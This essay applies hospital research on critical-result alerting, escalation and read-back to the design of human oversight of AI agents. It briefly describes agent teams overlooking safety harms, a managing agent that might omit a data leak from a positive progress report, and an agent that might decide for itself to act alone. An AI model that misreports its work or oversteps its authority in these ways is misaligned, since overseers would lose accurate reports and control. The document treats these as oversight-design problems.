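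*Less is More* (Kim, 2009) reports that a third of the misdirected pages concerned problems that needed attention within an hour, and 15% called for immediate action. The researchers counted a page as an error only if the doctor paged was off duty, so any pages sent to the wrong on-duty doctor would add to the total.

### How alerts go astray

Sometimes nobody has decided who should receive the alert. *The rules of actionable reporting* describes a poll of 96 delegates at a 2026 European radiology congress, in which 45% had no formal policy for alerting the doctor who requested a scan. Even with a policy, responsibility can be unclear. In *Emergency Physicians' Views of Direct Notification of Laboratory and Radiology Results*, a survey of about 60 doctors, 75% said their departments had standard procedures for abnormal results, but 43% said it wasn't always clear who should tell the patient.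 Most (65%) thought the doctor who ordered the test should be solely responsible for telling the patient, and 65% thought the patient's primary care doctor should follow up the result, whoever had ordered it. Adopting both views would split responsibility for abnormal results between two doctors.

The message may also have to pass through a go-between. *Baseline assessment of staff perception of critical value practices in government hospitals* asked staff at five hospitals in Kuwait who takes the laboratory's calls, allowing several answers. About 64% named the doctor who ordered the test, 61% named nurses and 10% said anyone working on the ward. A nurse at the bedside may be the best person to call, but somebody still has to pass the message to a doctor. Lundberg's original rule allowed a go-between only if that person agreed to find a physician who could act.

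Automatic messages can also fail to reach someone who can act. At a South African hospital, clinicians acknowledged critical results texted by software no faster than results phoned through by the laboratory. *Challenges with communication of critical laboratory results in a resource-limited setting* notes that some clinicians had not registered for the texts. Other alerts go to a ward the patient has left, or to a shared team inbox that no particular person is responsible for reading.

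Sunnybrook, one of the Toronto hospitals, changed its paging without buying anything. On a trial ward, it removed the lists of pager numbers so nurses could page doctors only through software linked to the current schedule. Each of the four medical teams had one resident (a doctor in specialist training) who took all its pages during a shift. Kim's article appeared before the hospital had results. Shieh, Chi and colleagues (2014), in *Assigning a team-based pager for on-call physicians reduces paging errors*, report that a similar system at another hospital made nurses much more confident that they knew how to contact the right doctor, especially in the services with the worst communication problems. This finding measures confidence rather than misdirected pages, but nurses who page doctors all day are likely to notice if they keep reaching the wrong person.

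### When two clinicians get the same alert

An obvious safeguard is to send the alert to a second person. *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) examines this practice at a VA medical centre in Houston. Between November 2007 and June 2008, the centre's clinics carried out 123,638 imaging studies, and radiologists marked 1,196 (about 1%) as abnormal enough to need action. Each triggered an electronic alert to the clinician who had ordered the scan. If that clinician was a trainee, a specialist or a stand-in, the patient's regular primary care clinician got an alert too.

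After two weeks, 217 alerts (18.1%) were still unopened. After four weeks, the researchers read the patients' records and phoned clinicians if they found no response. In 92 cases (7.7%) nobody had followed up the result, sometimes even though a clinician had opened the alert. Those 92 scans eventually led to 26 new diagnoses, including 11 cancers.

| | One clinician alerted (589 alerts) | Two clinicians alerted (607 alerts) | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
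|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened after two weeks | 71 (12.0%) | 146 (24.0%) | 2.02 (1.22 to 3.36) |
| No follow-up after four weeks | 39 (6.6%) | 53 (8.7%) | 1.99 (1.06 to 3.48) |

An alert sent to two people counted as opened if either opened it, which makes the first row more surprising. If each person had been as likely to ignore an alert as a clinician who received one alone, and the two had acted independently, both would have ignored only about 1.4% of alerts (12% of 12%) rather than the observed 24%.

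Singh and colleagues suggest that each clinician may have assumed the other would deal with the result. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that people are less likely to act when someone else could. Seven of the clinicians the researchers telephoned said, unprompted, that following up was somebody else's job.

The other explanation is that the two groups of alerts differed from the start. The hospital sent a second alert only when somebody other than the regular clinician had ordered the scan. Trainees, for example, worked in the clinics for half a day to a day every two weeks, and about half of the alerts for scans they had ordered stayed unopened. The researchers adjusted for trainees and specialty, but they couldn't adjust for everything. A primary care doctor who orders a scan is waiting for the result, but one who gets an alert about a surgeon's scan may not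 know why the surgeon wanted it.

This objection weakens the finding on late follow-up more than the finding on unopened alerts. Before adjustment, the difference in late follow-up between 8.7% and 6.6% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). The odds ratio of 1.99 comes from a model in which scans ordered in emergency care also had about half the odds of late follow-up (0.53) of those ordered in primary care. Multiplying the two gives 1.05, so an emergency scan with two alerts had about the same odds of late follow-up as a primary care scan with one. The model has to separate the effect of the second alert from that of who ordered the scan, which is hard because the two usually went together. The finding on unopened alerts is more reliable because the difference was large both before and after adjustment.

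A spoken message appeared to greatly reduce late follow-up. When the radiologist also spoke to a clinician, follow-up was late in three of 206 cases, compared with 84 of 745 when the clinician received only an electronic alert (adjusted odds ratio 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.38). However, radiologists at this hospital generally phoned only about emergencies, which doctors would have treated quickly anyway. Even when a result isn't urgent, a conversation has the advantage that both people know who has received the message.

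### A randomised test of naming one person

Better evidence that naming one person helps comes from software engineering. Engineers at Meta can ask a whole team, rather than one colleague, to review a code change. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, randomly divided 12,500 engineers into two groups. In one group, whenever an engineer assigned a change only to a team, software also assigned it to one person, picked at random from its three best suggestions. These changes spent 11.6% less time in review, and reviewers didn't spend measurably less time looking at each one. Changes that already had a named reviewer took no longer than before, though one developer worried that the extra assignments would take attention from other reviews.

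Rigby and colleagues assigned the groups at random, so the kind of code change can't explain the difference, though it might in the Houston study. But the software chose people who knew the code, so some of the gain may have come from their expertise or from an extra notification rather than from a sense of ownership. Because the team also stayed on the review, Meta's result supports making one person responsible while still letting the rest of the team see the alert.

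In another trial, Meta moved less busy reviewers up the list of suggestions. Engineers then chose the top suggestion for 20% of changes instead of 30%, because they skipped people who had time but didn't know the code. When software sends an agent's alert to whoever is free, there may be nobody to correct a bad choice of recipient, so the software has to select for expertise as well as availability.

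### Cover for absent colleagues

Naming a recipient helps only while that person is at work. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* analysed 88 VA investigations of delayed diagnoses in which computer systems played a part. Inadequate cover for absent staff contributed to 18 of the 88 cases, and unclear responsibility for follow-up to 11. In one case, biopsy results went to a clinician on maternity leave, and nobody was covering her inbox. In another, imaging results went to a resident who had finished the rotation and left. Delays also occurred when nobody covered for absent nurses, clerks and coordinators, who often book the next test.

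Involving two professionals didn't prevent these failures. A dermatologist advising by computer recommended that a patient come to the skin clinic. Neither the dermatologist nor the primary care doctor made the referral, because it was unclear whose job that was. In another case, a specialist and a primary care doctor both received the same biopsy results, and neither took appropriate action.

Cover can fail by overloading the person covering, as it did for the clinician who received more than 200 notifications in a day, though these reports can't show how often cover fails. VA practitioners reported a median of 63 alerts a day. At that rate, someone covering for two colleagues as well as doing their own work would receive about 190.

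In *The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays*, Wahls and Cram (2007) asked clinicians which changes would help most. The clinicians gave their highest rating to a standard procedure for handling results while the person who ordered them is away. Electronic confirmation that somebody had reviewed the result scored only slightly lower. The procedure should specify which alerts go to the covering person and which can wait, or it will only move the overload from one inbox to another.

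### Results that arrive after the patient has gone home

About 40% of hospital patients leave with at least one test result pending. By the time it arrives, the doctors who ordered the test may no longer be in contact with the patient, and the family doctor may not know the test was done. *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge*, the 2026 survey at a children's hospital in Virginia, asked 25 hospital paediatricians and 25 residents about these results. Only three of the paediatricians and two of the residents said it was always or often clear who should follow them up.

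The survey followed a case at the hospital. The night before a child was due to go home, the child complained of pain when urinating, and a resident ordered a urine culture. The team that discharged the child didn't know about the test. The culture grew *E. coli*, but nobody followed up the result. Several days later the child came back with sepsis from the infection and needed intensive care before recovering fully. A positive urine culture often isn't on a laboratory's critical list, but adding it might not have been the best remedy. The discharging team needed to know that a result was pending and who would read it.

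The hospital also found that its inpatient clinicians took 8.4 days on average to mark a result as done, and department averages ranged from 0.4 to 44 days. Some clinicians had probably acted on results well before marking them done, but a department that averages 44 days can't rely on its inbox to show which patients still need attention.

The researchers recommend that doctors who work in shifts consider sharing responsibility for these results. Most of the residents (68%) liked the idea, but only 32% of the paediatricians did. The Houston findings are a reason for caution, because doctors who share responsibility can each leave the result to another. A team can share the work more safely if the rota names one doctor each day who must clear the list.

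AI agents leave results pending too. A coding agent may submit a change at 5 p.m. and end its session, and the full test suite may fail at midnight. If the failure notice goes only to the closed session, nobody will see it. Before a session closes, the system should list each pending result and assign it to a person, not necessarily the user who started the task.

### Diffused responsibility in teams of agents

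Agents can also leave problems to one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a project manager and eight coders all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No solution could do both, so the agents had to choose between missing patients and overspending.

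With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. For the two least capable models, the gap was five points or less. In a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five. Deployers therefore can't assume that a better model will make a better team, or that a team that does well on one task will do well on another.

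A separate model read the transcripts of the sepsis task. Each coder on a team tended to stay within its own part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished software on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The researchers didn't assign the behaviours at random, so they can't be sure that the behaviours caused the gap.

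The researchers then tried several ways to close the gap. In one, the project manager made a single coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any file. This raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points across the five models, slightly more than a single agent's 24-point advantage. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points and made it more consistent across models. Catching more cases also meant spending more, because the two goals conflicted.

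Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap. Neither did requiring coders to report any safety concern to the project manager, which suggests that an escalation channel is not enough on its own. In ordinary teams, an agent noticed the harm in only about a quarter of runs, so the agents usually had nothing to report. The project manager could read files but not edit them, so it depended on a coder to make any correction. The safety lead was responsible for looking for problems and could fix them itself.

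The evidence from the news recommender is weaker. Naming a safety lead made almost no difference there, but a lead and a written specification together closed about two-thirds of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and other companies' models may divide work differently.

A deployer can reasonably copy the combination of a lead and a specification, but alerts still need a human recipient. In many agent teams, a managing agent collects reports from the others and decides what to tell the user, making it a go-between like the clerk on a hospital ward. If the safety lead finds that customer data is leaking, it should alert the responsible person directly and inform the managing agent separately. Otherwise the managing agent may leave the leak out of a positive progress report.

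### Choosing the recipient for an agent's alert

Most agent products send their questions to whoever started the task. That person usually knows best what they wanted, but may not be the right person to decide. Suppose an accounts assistant asks an agent to process supplier payments and goes home. At 2 a.m., the agent finds that a supplier's bank details have changed and asks whether to release £30,000. The assistant is asleep, and in any case can only approve payments up to £5,000. If the task repeats every month, the assistant may also have changed jobs before a later run.

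The system should therefore choose the recipient when it sends the alert, not when the task starts. The recipient needs to be on duty, have authority over this kind of action and know enough to judge it. A company can address the alert to a role, such as "duty payments manager", and have software look up who holds that role at the time. The person who started the task can still explain what they intended, even if they can't approve the payment.

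The software should read the same rota that staff use to swap shifts and book leave. A separate copy may contain errors, as the whiteboard in Toronto did, or miss later changes. The software should also be linked to personnel records, so that when somebody leaves or changes jobs, their scheduled agents and open alerts move to a new owner the same day. At the end of a shift, the outgoing owner should keep each open alert until the incoming one accepts it. A company can check all this by sending harmless test alerts at odd hours and counting how many reach someone who is on duty and authorised. A failure rate of one in seven would be about as bad as that of the Toronto hospitals' paging.

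The duty manager shouldn't receive every prompt meant for a colleague who is asleep. If the supplier can wait for the £30,000, the agent can hold the payment until the usual approver arrives.

Each alert should name its one owner. Other people may need to know about it, but their copies should be marked as information only, name the owner and have no button for approving the action. Too many copies become a burden. In the VA focus groups run by Hysong and colleagues, one doctor described getting half a dozen notifications about a single referral, when all that mattered was the appointment date or a cancellation. For most people who get copies, one message when the owner has made a decision is enough. If one of them sees that the owner needs help, they should be able to take over the alert, and the system should then make them its sole owner. If the owner doesn't answer, the alert moves up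 the escalation ladder.

Some actions, such as very large payments, rightly need two approvals. But the first approver may assume that the second will check carefully, while the second trusts the first signature. Giving them different things to check reduces this risk. One could phone the supplier to confirm the new bank details while the other checks that the goods arrived, and the agent would release the payment only after both had recorded what they found.

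## Acknowledgement, time limits and what happens while nobody answers

An alert can go to the right doctor while that doctor is operating, asleep or looking at another screen. In each case the sender hears nothing and needs a rule for what to do next.

Tygerberg Hospital in Cape Town had no such rule when its laboratory phoned or texted 2,451 critical results to clinicians over six months in 2021 and 2022. According to *Challenges with communication of critical laboratory results in a resource-limited setting*, clinicians opened only 68.6% of them on the computer system within 24 hours, though the researchers had expected them to do so within about four. Clinicians had probably heard some of the other results from a nurse and acted on them. *A survey of doctors’ perspectives on critical laboratory result communication* (Davids, Zemlin and Kruger, 2025) later found that 31% of 74 doctors in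 the city did not always look up a critical result that somebody outside the laboratory had passed on. But the laboratory couldn't tell which unopened results clinicians had heard this way and which nobody had taken in.

A closed loop removes that uncertainty. The sender sends the alert and waits a set time for an acknowledgement. If none comes, the alert goes to the next person on the escalation ladder, and at some point the sender switches to another channel, such as a phone call instead of a text. The loop closes only when somebody records either who accepted the alert and when, or what the sender did after nobody answered.

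### Emory's list of unfinished calls

Emory's technologists used to keep phoning about a critical result until somebody answered. Under the new procedure that CAP TODAY describes, a technologist who gets no answer on the first call records in a comment whom they tried and when, which marks the result as incomplete. Every seven minutes the computer prints a list of incomplete calls for customer service staff, who keep phoning until they deliver the result. The task never goes back to the technologist. If customer service staff have trouble, they call the resident on duty, who tries the patient's own clinician and then the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge. The resident also phones outpatients and tells them to go to the emergency department.

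The list prints even when it is empty, with a line saying that no calls are incomplete, so staff can tell a quiet shift from a broken program. A fault at National University Hospital in Singapore shows why this is useful. In February 2022 the hospital began sending critical results to doctors by automatic message instead of by phone. By August the laboratory had noticed that no message went out if the ordering doctor's name was longer than ten characters. A doctor who received nothing had no reason to think that anything was missing. The hospital's *Failure of Critical Lab Result Notification via HMS (related to doctor’s name)* (2022) said that staff would phone those doctors until the fault was fixed.

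Emory's list might not have caught that fault either, because it includes a result only after a technologist records a failed call. A safer list would start with every critical result and remove each one only once it was recorded as closed, so a result nobody tried to report would stay on the list. For the same reason, the timer on an agent's alert should start when the event happens, not when the message is sent.

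Laboratories differ most over what to do when nobody answers. If staff follow UI Diagnostic Laboratories' *Critical Laboratory Tests and Values* to the letter, when they can't deliver a result to an outside clinic, they pass it to client services to call back in business hours. In the Cape Town survey, 16 of the 74 doctors thought the laboratory should give up after three calls in an hour. Emory's approach seems better for outpatients, because it gets the patient to a place that can treat them without anyone prescribing over the phone. Relias Media's *Reporting test results requires vigilance* puts the share of calls that never get through at between 0.1% and 0.3%, which would be about 80 to 230 a year at Emory's old rate of 1,500 calls a week.

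### Read-back and the errors it catches

Even a call that gets through can leave the recipient with the wrong information. In *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004) found that read-back caught 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5%). Read-back took 12.8 seconds a call, or about six minutes for each error caught.

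Tygerberg's chemical pathologists found a higher error rate when they monitored every critical result they phoned out in April 2008, with 51 errors in 472 calls (10.8%). About two-thirds of the errors involved the patient's folder number, which recipients often failed to write down. Excluding those errors, the rate was 3.8%, close to the earlier figure. Doctors had the highest error rate (20%), but they took only about 60 of the calls.

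Neither study shows how many of these errors would have hurt a patient. A doctor who omits a folder number may still know whose result it is. But a read-back takes so little effort that it would be worthwhile even if very few of the errors were dangerous, and most hospitals have adopted it. CAP Today's *Study findings in brief* summarises a study of 121 institutions in which 96% of calls included a read-back.

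People can still approve the wrong action when they read a request on a screen instead of hearing it. Most of the Tygerberg errors concerned the patient's identity rather than the result, which suggests checking that the reviewer knows what the agent will act on. If an agent asks to delete a database, the reviewer could have to type the database's name instead of clicking "yes". This works only if the reviewer has to think about the name, so they shouldn't be able to copy it from the prompt.

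An agent can also read back a user's answer. If a user answers an agent's question with "fine, clear out the old ones", the agent can reply that it is about to delete 312 orders placed before January 2020, then wait for confirmation before acting. Some exchanges will still leave the question unresolved. CHS's *Critical Values Policy* (2023), from a hospital group in Buffalo, New York, tells staff to stop texting and speak to the recipient if two exchanges haven't cleared up a question. A deployer could set a similar limit, after which the agent stops asking and a colleague talks to the user.

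### How well closed loops work

A hospital in Singapore audited 1,680 critical results in seven rounds between November 2007 and January 2011. During that time it replaced telephone calls with automatic texts. If nobody acknowledged a text, software escalated it, and staff telephoned as a last resort.

| | Telephone calls only | Texts, automatic escalation and telephone back-up |
|---|---|---|
| Results acknowledged | 84.2% | 100% |
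| Median time to acknowledgement | 23 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Results on which a doctor intervened | 84.0% | 93.7% |
| Median time to intervention | 109 minutes | 21 minutes |

The texts probably explain only part of the improvement. Under the new system, doctors intervened no more often after a text alone than after a text followed by a phone call. This is a good result for the phone calls, since staff made them only when a text had failed.

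Doctors acknowledged results 11 minutes sooner but intervened 88 minutes sooner, so faster acknowledgement can't explain most of the improvement in treatment times. Perhaps the old calls often went to a nurse who then had to find a doctor, or perhaps the hospital improved in other ways over those three years. A before-and-after audit can't separate these explanations. The 100% acknowledgement rate is partly a result of the design, because a loop of this kind keeps going until somebody acknowledges the result.

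A pilot at Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta shows how much an alert system can depend on its back-up. For three months in 2019, software sent critical results from intensive care to the phones of the patient's doctors. If nobody acknowledged a result within ten minutes, a technician phoned. *Push notifications for critical labs results* (Adhyaru, Hilburn and colleagues, 2023) reports that doctors acknowledged 82 of 1,414 results (5.8%). Some doctors had already seen the result in the patient's record and dismissed the notification. Other notifications went to members of the team who weren't on call.

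Adhyaru and colleagues count the pilot as saving technicians ten minutes for each acknowledgement, or about 14 hours in total. But the notification step also delayed the phone call for every result that wasn't acknowledged in time. Only about 66 acknowledgements came within ten minutes, so if technicians followed the procedure, they waited ten minutes before phoning about each of the other 1,350 or so results, which adds up to about 225 hours. When hardly anyone responds to the first step, it mostly delays the step that works. Grady could have phoned immediately and sent the notification as well.

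Automatic messages have worked much better elsewhere. Parl's *Crisis values* describes a pager system with automatic escalation that replaced more than 10,000 calls a year. Doctors took a median of less than three minutes to acknowledge a page, although the median doesn't show how many pages they never acknowledged.

*Effectiveness of Automated Notification and Customer Service Call Centers*, a review by Liebow, Derzon and colleagues for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, compared automatic messages with call centres, where dedicated staff phone clinicians for the laboratory. It found four usable studies of automatic messages, two of them randomised trials of paging. All four reported faster communication, but only two gave enough data to calculate an effect size. The average effect was 0.42 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.62), which means an automatic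 message would be faster than a manual one about 62% of the time. Only one of the four studies was of good quality, and the reviewers made no recommendation for or against automatic messages. They had excluded an earlier paper by the Singapore team because of several biases in how it measured the change.

Liebow and colleagues recommended call centres on the basis of five studies with an average odds ratio of 22.1 (17.1 to 28.6). An odds ratio that large can make the improvement seem bigger than it was. At Geisinger Medical Center, the share of calls completed within 30 minutes rose from 50% to 95.5%, which is an odds ratio of 21 even though the share slightly less than doubled. Geisinger's result was also so precise that it dominates the average. Most of the call-centre studies were unpublished reports submitted by the hospitals themselves, and Liebow and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals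 with disappointing results may not have submitted them.

Still, the two practices with the best results, call centres and the Singapore system, both make somebody responsible for trying again. However, call-centre staff can't answer a doctor's questions about the result. An agent can avoid this problem by including the evidence in its alert, so that the third or fourth person to receive it doesn't have to ask the first.

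### The arithmetic of a ladder

If each of three people on an escalation ladder misses 20% of alerts, independently of the others, then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of alerts go unanswered. Out of 1,000 alerts, the first person answers 800, the second 160 and the third 32, which leaves eight.

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the messaging system is down when the alert goes out, in which case nobody receives it. The unanswered share becomes 5% + (95% × 0.8%), or about 5.8%, which is 58 alerts in 1,000 instead of eight. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the outage, so adding a fourth person helps very little:

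| Ladder | Alerts nobody answers |
|---|---|
| Three people, no outages | 0.8% |
| Three people on one messaging system, down 5% of the time | 5.8% |
| Four people on that system | 5.2% |
| Three people, the third reached by ordinary telephone | 1.8% |

Moving one person to a channel that doesn't share the fault removes most of the risk. Two apps that look up phone numbers in the same staff directory are not separate channels, because both will fail if the directory is wrong.

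People can also miss the same alert without any technical fault. Three engineers on the same team may all be on the same flight or at the same party. A deployer can check for this by comparing the share of alerts that go all the way up the ladder unanswered with the share expected if each person's misses were independent. If each of the three misses 20% of alerts, the expected share is 0.8%. If the actual share is 4%, their absences are probably connected, and somebody from another team or time zone should take one of the places.

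The ladder makes only one person at a time responsible for the alert. Alerting all three people at once would be quicker, but each might then leave the alert to the others, as seems to have happened with the scan results in Houston.

### Choosing the time limits

Hospitals differ widely in how long they wait before trying something else. Emory's list appears every seven minutes and Grady's technicians waited ten, while CHS allows 60 minutes for a reply to a secure text. UK guidance recommends reporting a critical result within two hours, so waiting for that reply could take up half of that time.

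The time limit also affects how good a hospital's record looks. *Critical insights* (2026) reports that one laboratory communicated 99.82% of its critical results within 30 minutes, and contrasts this with a study in which only 86.9% met a 15-minute target. The difference may reflect better performance at the first laboratory or just its easier target.

Designers can set time limits by working backwards from the harm. Suppose an agent finds that a misconfigured server is exposing customer records, and the company wants the leak closed within 30 minutes. If closing it takes five minutes, that leaves 25 minutes to find someone, or about eight for each of three people. With an hour for each, the third person would first hear about the leak after two hours. The limits needn't be equal. If the first person almost always answers within three minutes or not at all, an eight-minute limit wastes about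 five minutes when they don't answer.

Choosing a better first recipient also saves time. One hospital used to phone critical results to the doctor who had admitted the patient, then switched to the doctor who had most recently written in the patient's record. Harris, Leech and colleagues found in *Improving Critical Value Read-Back Failure Rate by Modifying the Notification Procedure* that the share of results without a successful read-back after five minutes fell from 49.5% to 31.3%. After 30 minutes there was no significant difference, apparently because further attempts had made up for a poor first choice.

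Recipients can also shorten the wait by refusing an alert. Chung and Adem's *How do we utilize information technology to reduce telephone call* describes a messaging application in which the clinician must either acknowledge or refuse a critical result, and which sends the answer back to the laboratory. A doctor in the middle of a procedure can quickly refuse, and the alert can go to someone else without waiting for the timer to run out. An agent's alert should have a similar button for "I can't deal with this now".

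### When holding a result causes the delay

In some systems, the alert process also delays the result itself. Emory's software released an ordinary troponin result to the patient's record in an average of three minutes. It held critical results, which came from the patients most likely to be having a heart attack, until a technologist had phoned somebody and heard the result read back. Those results took 30 minutes on average to appear, with a median of 11, so a minority must have taken much longer than half an hour.

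An extra 27 minutes for each of 167 critical troponin calls a week adds up to 75 hours of delay. This was one reason Emory raised its troponin limit. The emergency department accepted the change because a tracking board showed its staff when results were ready. Emory could also have released every result immediately and made the calls at the same time, so that waiting for a call wouldn't delay a doctor who had already seen the result. Parl's laboratory does something similar with potassium and glucose, reporting critical results to the emergency department before repeating the test.

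People who deploy agents should separate findings from actions in the same way. If an agent finds a security hole, it can immediately post the finding to the team's dashboard and ask for an acknowledgement. Only the action that needs permission, such as shutting down the affected server, has to wait.

### What an agent can do while it waits

An agent waiting for an answer has more options than a laboratory does. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six interventions besides allowing or refusing an action: pause, escalate, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it until a condition is met, and roll back something already done. Four defaults cover most cases where an agent is waiting.

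| Default while nobody answers | Suitable when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Every remaining step depends on the answer | The task may be left half finished |
| Continue with unaffected work | The task has separate parts | Some of the work may need redoing |
| Take a reversible step | Harm is growing | The step may disrupt other people |
| Let the request expire as a refusal | The action is irreversible and can wait | Legitimate work doesn't get done |

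In the earlier example, an agent finds changed bank details for a £30,000 payment at 2 a.m. It can hold that payment and keep paying the other suppliers. If nobody has answered its request by the bank's daily deadline, the request expires, and the agent reports in the morning that it did not pay. Deciding which payments are unaffected takes some thought, though. If 12 suppliers' details changed on the same night, somebody may have broken into the supplier list, and the agent should hold every payment.

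Before an agent pauses to wait for an answer, it should save its progress, release anything other people need and give up any powerful credentials. If it pauses while it has a database table locked, nobody else can use the table, possibly all night. Tallam's design gives each permission an expiry time, so an agent that resumes after a long pause can't rely on authority it was granted the day before. Tallam has tested the software that makes these decisions, but not the whole design with a live agent.

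*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when an agent should ask a person and when it should carry on. In the model, several agents share one person, and each lacks a fact it needs, such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept. In each period, an agent can search old records for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also submit a question and keep working or searching until the answer comes. If it finds the fact first, it withdraws the question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

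Searching becomes less worthwhile with each failure, because a failed search makes it more likely that the fact isn't in the records. Let r be the chance that the records contain it, and s the chance that one search finds it if they do. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

r × s × (1 − s)^k ÷ (1 − r + r × (1 − s)^k).

If r is 60% and s is 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success. If each search fails, the next three have chances of 21%, 14% and 8%. The agent should therefore search a few times at most and then ask. The number of searches depends on how burdensome a search is compared with an interruption.

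An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask its question before starting that work. Suppose it has 60 minutes of work that doesn't depend on the answer, and the person usually takes 45 minutes to reply. If the agent asks at the start, the answer usually arrives while it is still working, whereas if it asks after finishing the other work, it usually sits idle for 45 minutes.

Wang and colleagues also prove that no rule that ranks each question by its own task alone can give the best order for answering them, because every answer keeps the other agents waiting. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible and 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules.

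In the model, the person is equally likely to be available in every period, but people sleep for eight hours at a time. An agent that expects to need an answer overnight should ask before its user leaves, even if it has hardly searched. The model also leaves out wrong answers and dangerous actions, so it can guide decisions about efficiency but not safety.

An agent can withdraw a question if it finds the missing fact itself, such as a delivery time in last year's orders. But if it has asked for permission to delete a database, it shouldn't treat the user's approval of a similar deletion last year as the answer. Someone with authority over the current action has to approve it.

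### Why silence should not count as consent

Some systems tell a person that an action will go ahead at a certain time unless they object. This treats silence as agreement, but silence has many other causes. At Grady, about 95% of notifications had no acknowledgement after ten minutes, and some recipients weren't on duty. At National University Hospital, doctors with long names didn't respond because nobody had sent them anything.

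Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 requests a year for irreversible actions, and the escalation ladder on a single messaging system leaves 58 of them unanswered. Suppose also that 2% of requests are mistakes that would each cost £50,000. If the agents carried out all 58 unanswered requests, the mistakes would cost £58,000 a year on average. If they treated silence as refusal, they would delay about 57 sound actions, which would cost about £2,850 at £50 per delay.

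The result depends on the stakes. For an action that costs £10 to undo, the same error rate gives an expected loss of 20p, and delaying the action would probably cost more. "I will do this at noon unless you object" is then a reasonable message because it lets people intervene without requiring them to, but it would not be reasonable before deleting the only copy of something.

If silence counted as consent, an attacker who can influence an agent could also get a dangerous action approved by having the agent request it at 3 a.m. on a public holiday, or by having it send so many requests that nobody reaches the one that matters. If silence means refusal, the same tricks only cause a delay. Tallam's design follows a similar principle from computer security, under which an action runs only if every control that applies to it explicitly allows it, so a failed control blocks the action.

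Requests should also expire because circumstances can change before anyone answers. Suppose an agent asks at 2 a.m. to delete a folder of unused files, and the user approves at 9 a.m. By then a colleague may have saved new work there, which the approval didn't cover. The agent should check that nothing relevant has changed before it acts on a late approval, and ask again if something has.

### When stopping does harm

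Refusal is a safe default only if doing nothing causes no harm. Suppose an agent asks for permission to renew a website's security certificate, which expires on Friday. If nobody answers before then, browsers will warn customers away from the site. The deadline is known weeks ahead, so the agent should ask early and escalate further as Friday approaches. The company could also authorise routine renewals in advance and require approval only for unusual ones.

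An agent should ask its questions before starting a long operation. If step seven of a ten-step database move will require approval, the agent should get it before step one, while stopping is still harmless. If that is impossible, the plan should include points where the agent can pause with everything still working, and the agent should wait only at those points.

An emergency such as a live data leak leaves no time for either. Emory's last step is a useful model. A resident who can't reach an outpatient's doctor sends the patient to the emergency department rather than changing their drugs. This limited step does little harm if the result turns out to be wrong. Similarly, an agent that detects customer records leaving the company could block outgoing transfers from the one account involved, preserve the logs and keep alerting people. It shouldn't delete the account or shut down the whole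 service. Even a block can do harm if the transfers were legitimate. If a long outage would do more harm than a renewed leak, the block should lift automatically after a set time unless a person extends it.

People should choose these emergency steps in advance, while they have time to consider what could go wrong. An agent that decides for itself when a situation is urgent enough to act alone is setting its own limits, and it may misread the situation. For each kind of alert, the alert list can specify the one step the agent may take if nobody answers. If no step is listed, the agent should hold the action and keep calling.

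## From acknowledgement to action

A closed loop ends when somebody accepts the alert, even if nobody then treats the patient or repairs the server. Singh and Thomas (2010), in *Notification of Abnormal Lab Test Results In An Electronic Medical Record*, measured how often clinicians opened an alert about an abnormal result and then failed to act on it in time.

### Opened alerts that nobody followed up

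Between May and December 2008, an electronic record system sent clinicians 1,163 alerts about outpatients. Each reported one of four results: very high long-term blood sugar, a positive hepatitis C test, a high PSA (a possible sign of prostate cancer) or a high TSH (a sign of an underactive thyroid). These results usually aren't emergencies, but somebody has to respond within weeks. Researchers counted an alert as opened if the clinician clicked on it within two weeks. They then read patients' records and contacted clinicians to find out whether anyone had acted within 30 days.

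| | Opened | Not opened | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | 1,044 | 119 | 1,163 |
| Late follow-up | 6.4% (about 67) | 10.1% (about 12) | 6.8% (79) |

The difference between 6.4% and 10.1% could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Clinicians opened most of the alerts, so about 67 of the 79 late cases came from opened alerts. Opening the other 119 alerts could have prevented at most about 12 late cases.

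An unopened alert did not reliably indicate neglect either. Clinicians followed up about 107 of the 119 on time, presumably because they saw the result in the patient's record or heard about it from a colleague. A manager who chased only unopened alerts would have reminded clinicians of results they handled on time anyway, and would have missed 85% of the late ones. The scan alerts in Houston showed a similar pattern, with late follow-up for 7.3% of opened alerts and 9.7% of unopened ones.

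Whether the problem was new mattered much more. The odds of late follow-up were about seven times as high for a new diagnosis as for a known one (odds ratio 7.35, 95% confidence interval 4.16 to 12.97). A patient with known diabetes usually has a prescription and another appointment, so a bad result gets attention even if nobody responds to the alert. Someone with a first positive hepatitis C test has neither until a clinician arranges them. About 17% of the alerts came from unnecessary tests, and the odds of late follow-up were much lower for these (odds ratio 0.24).

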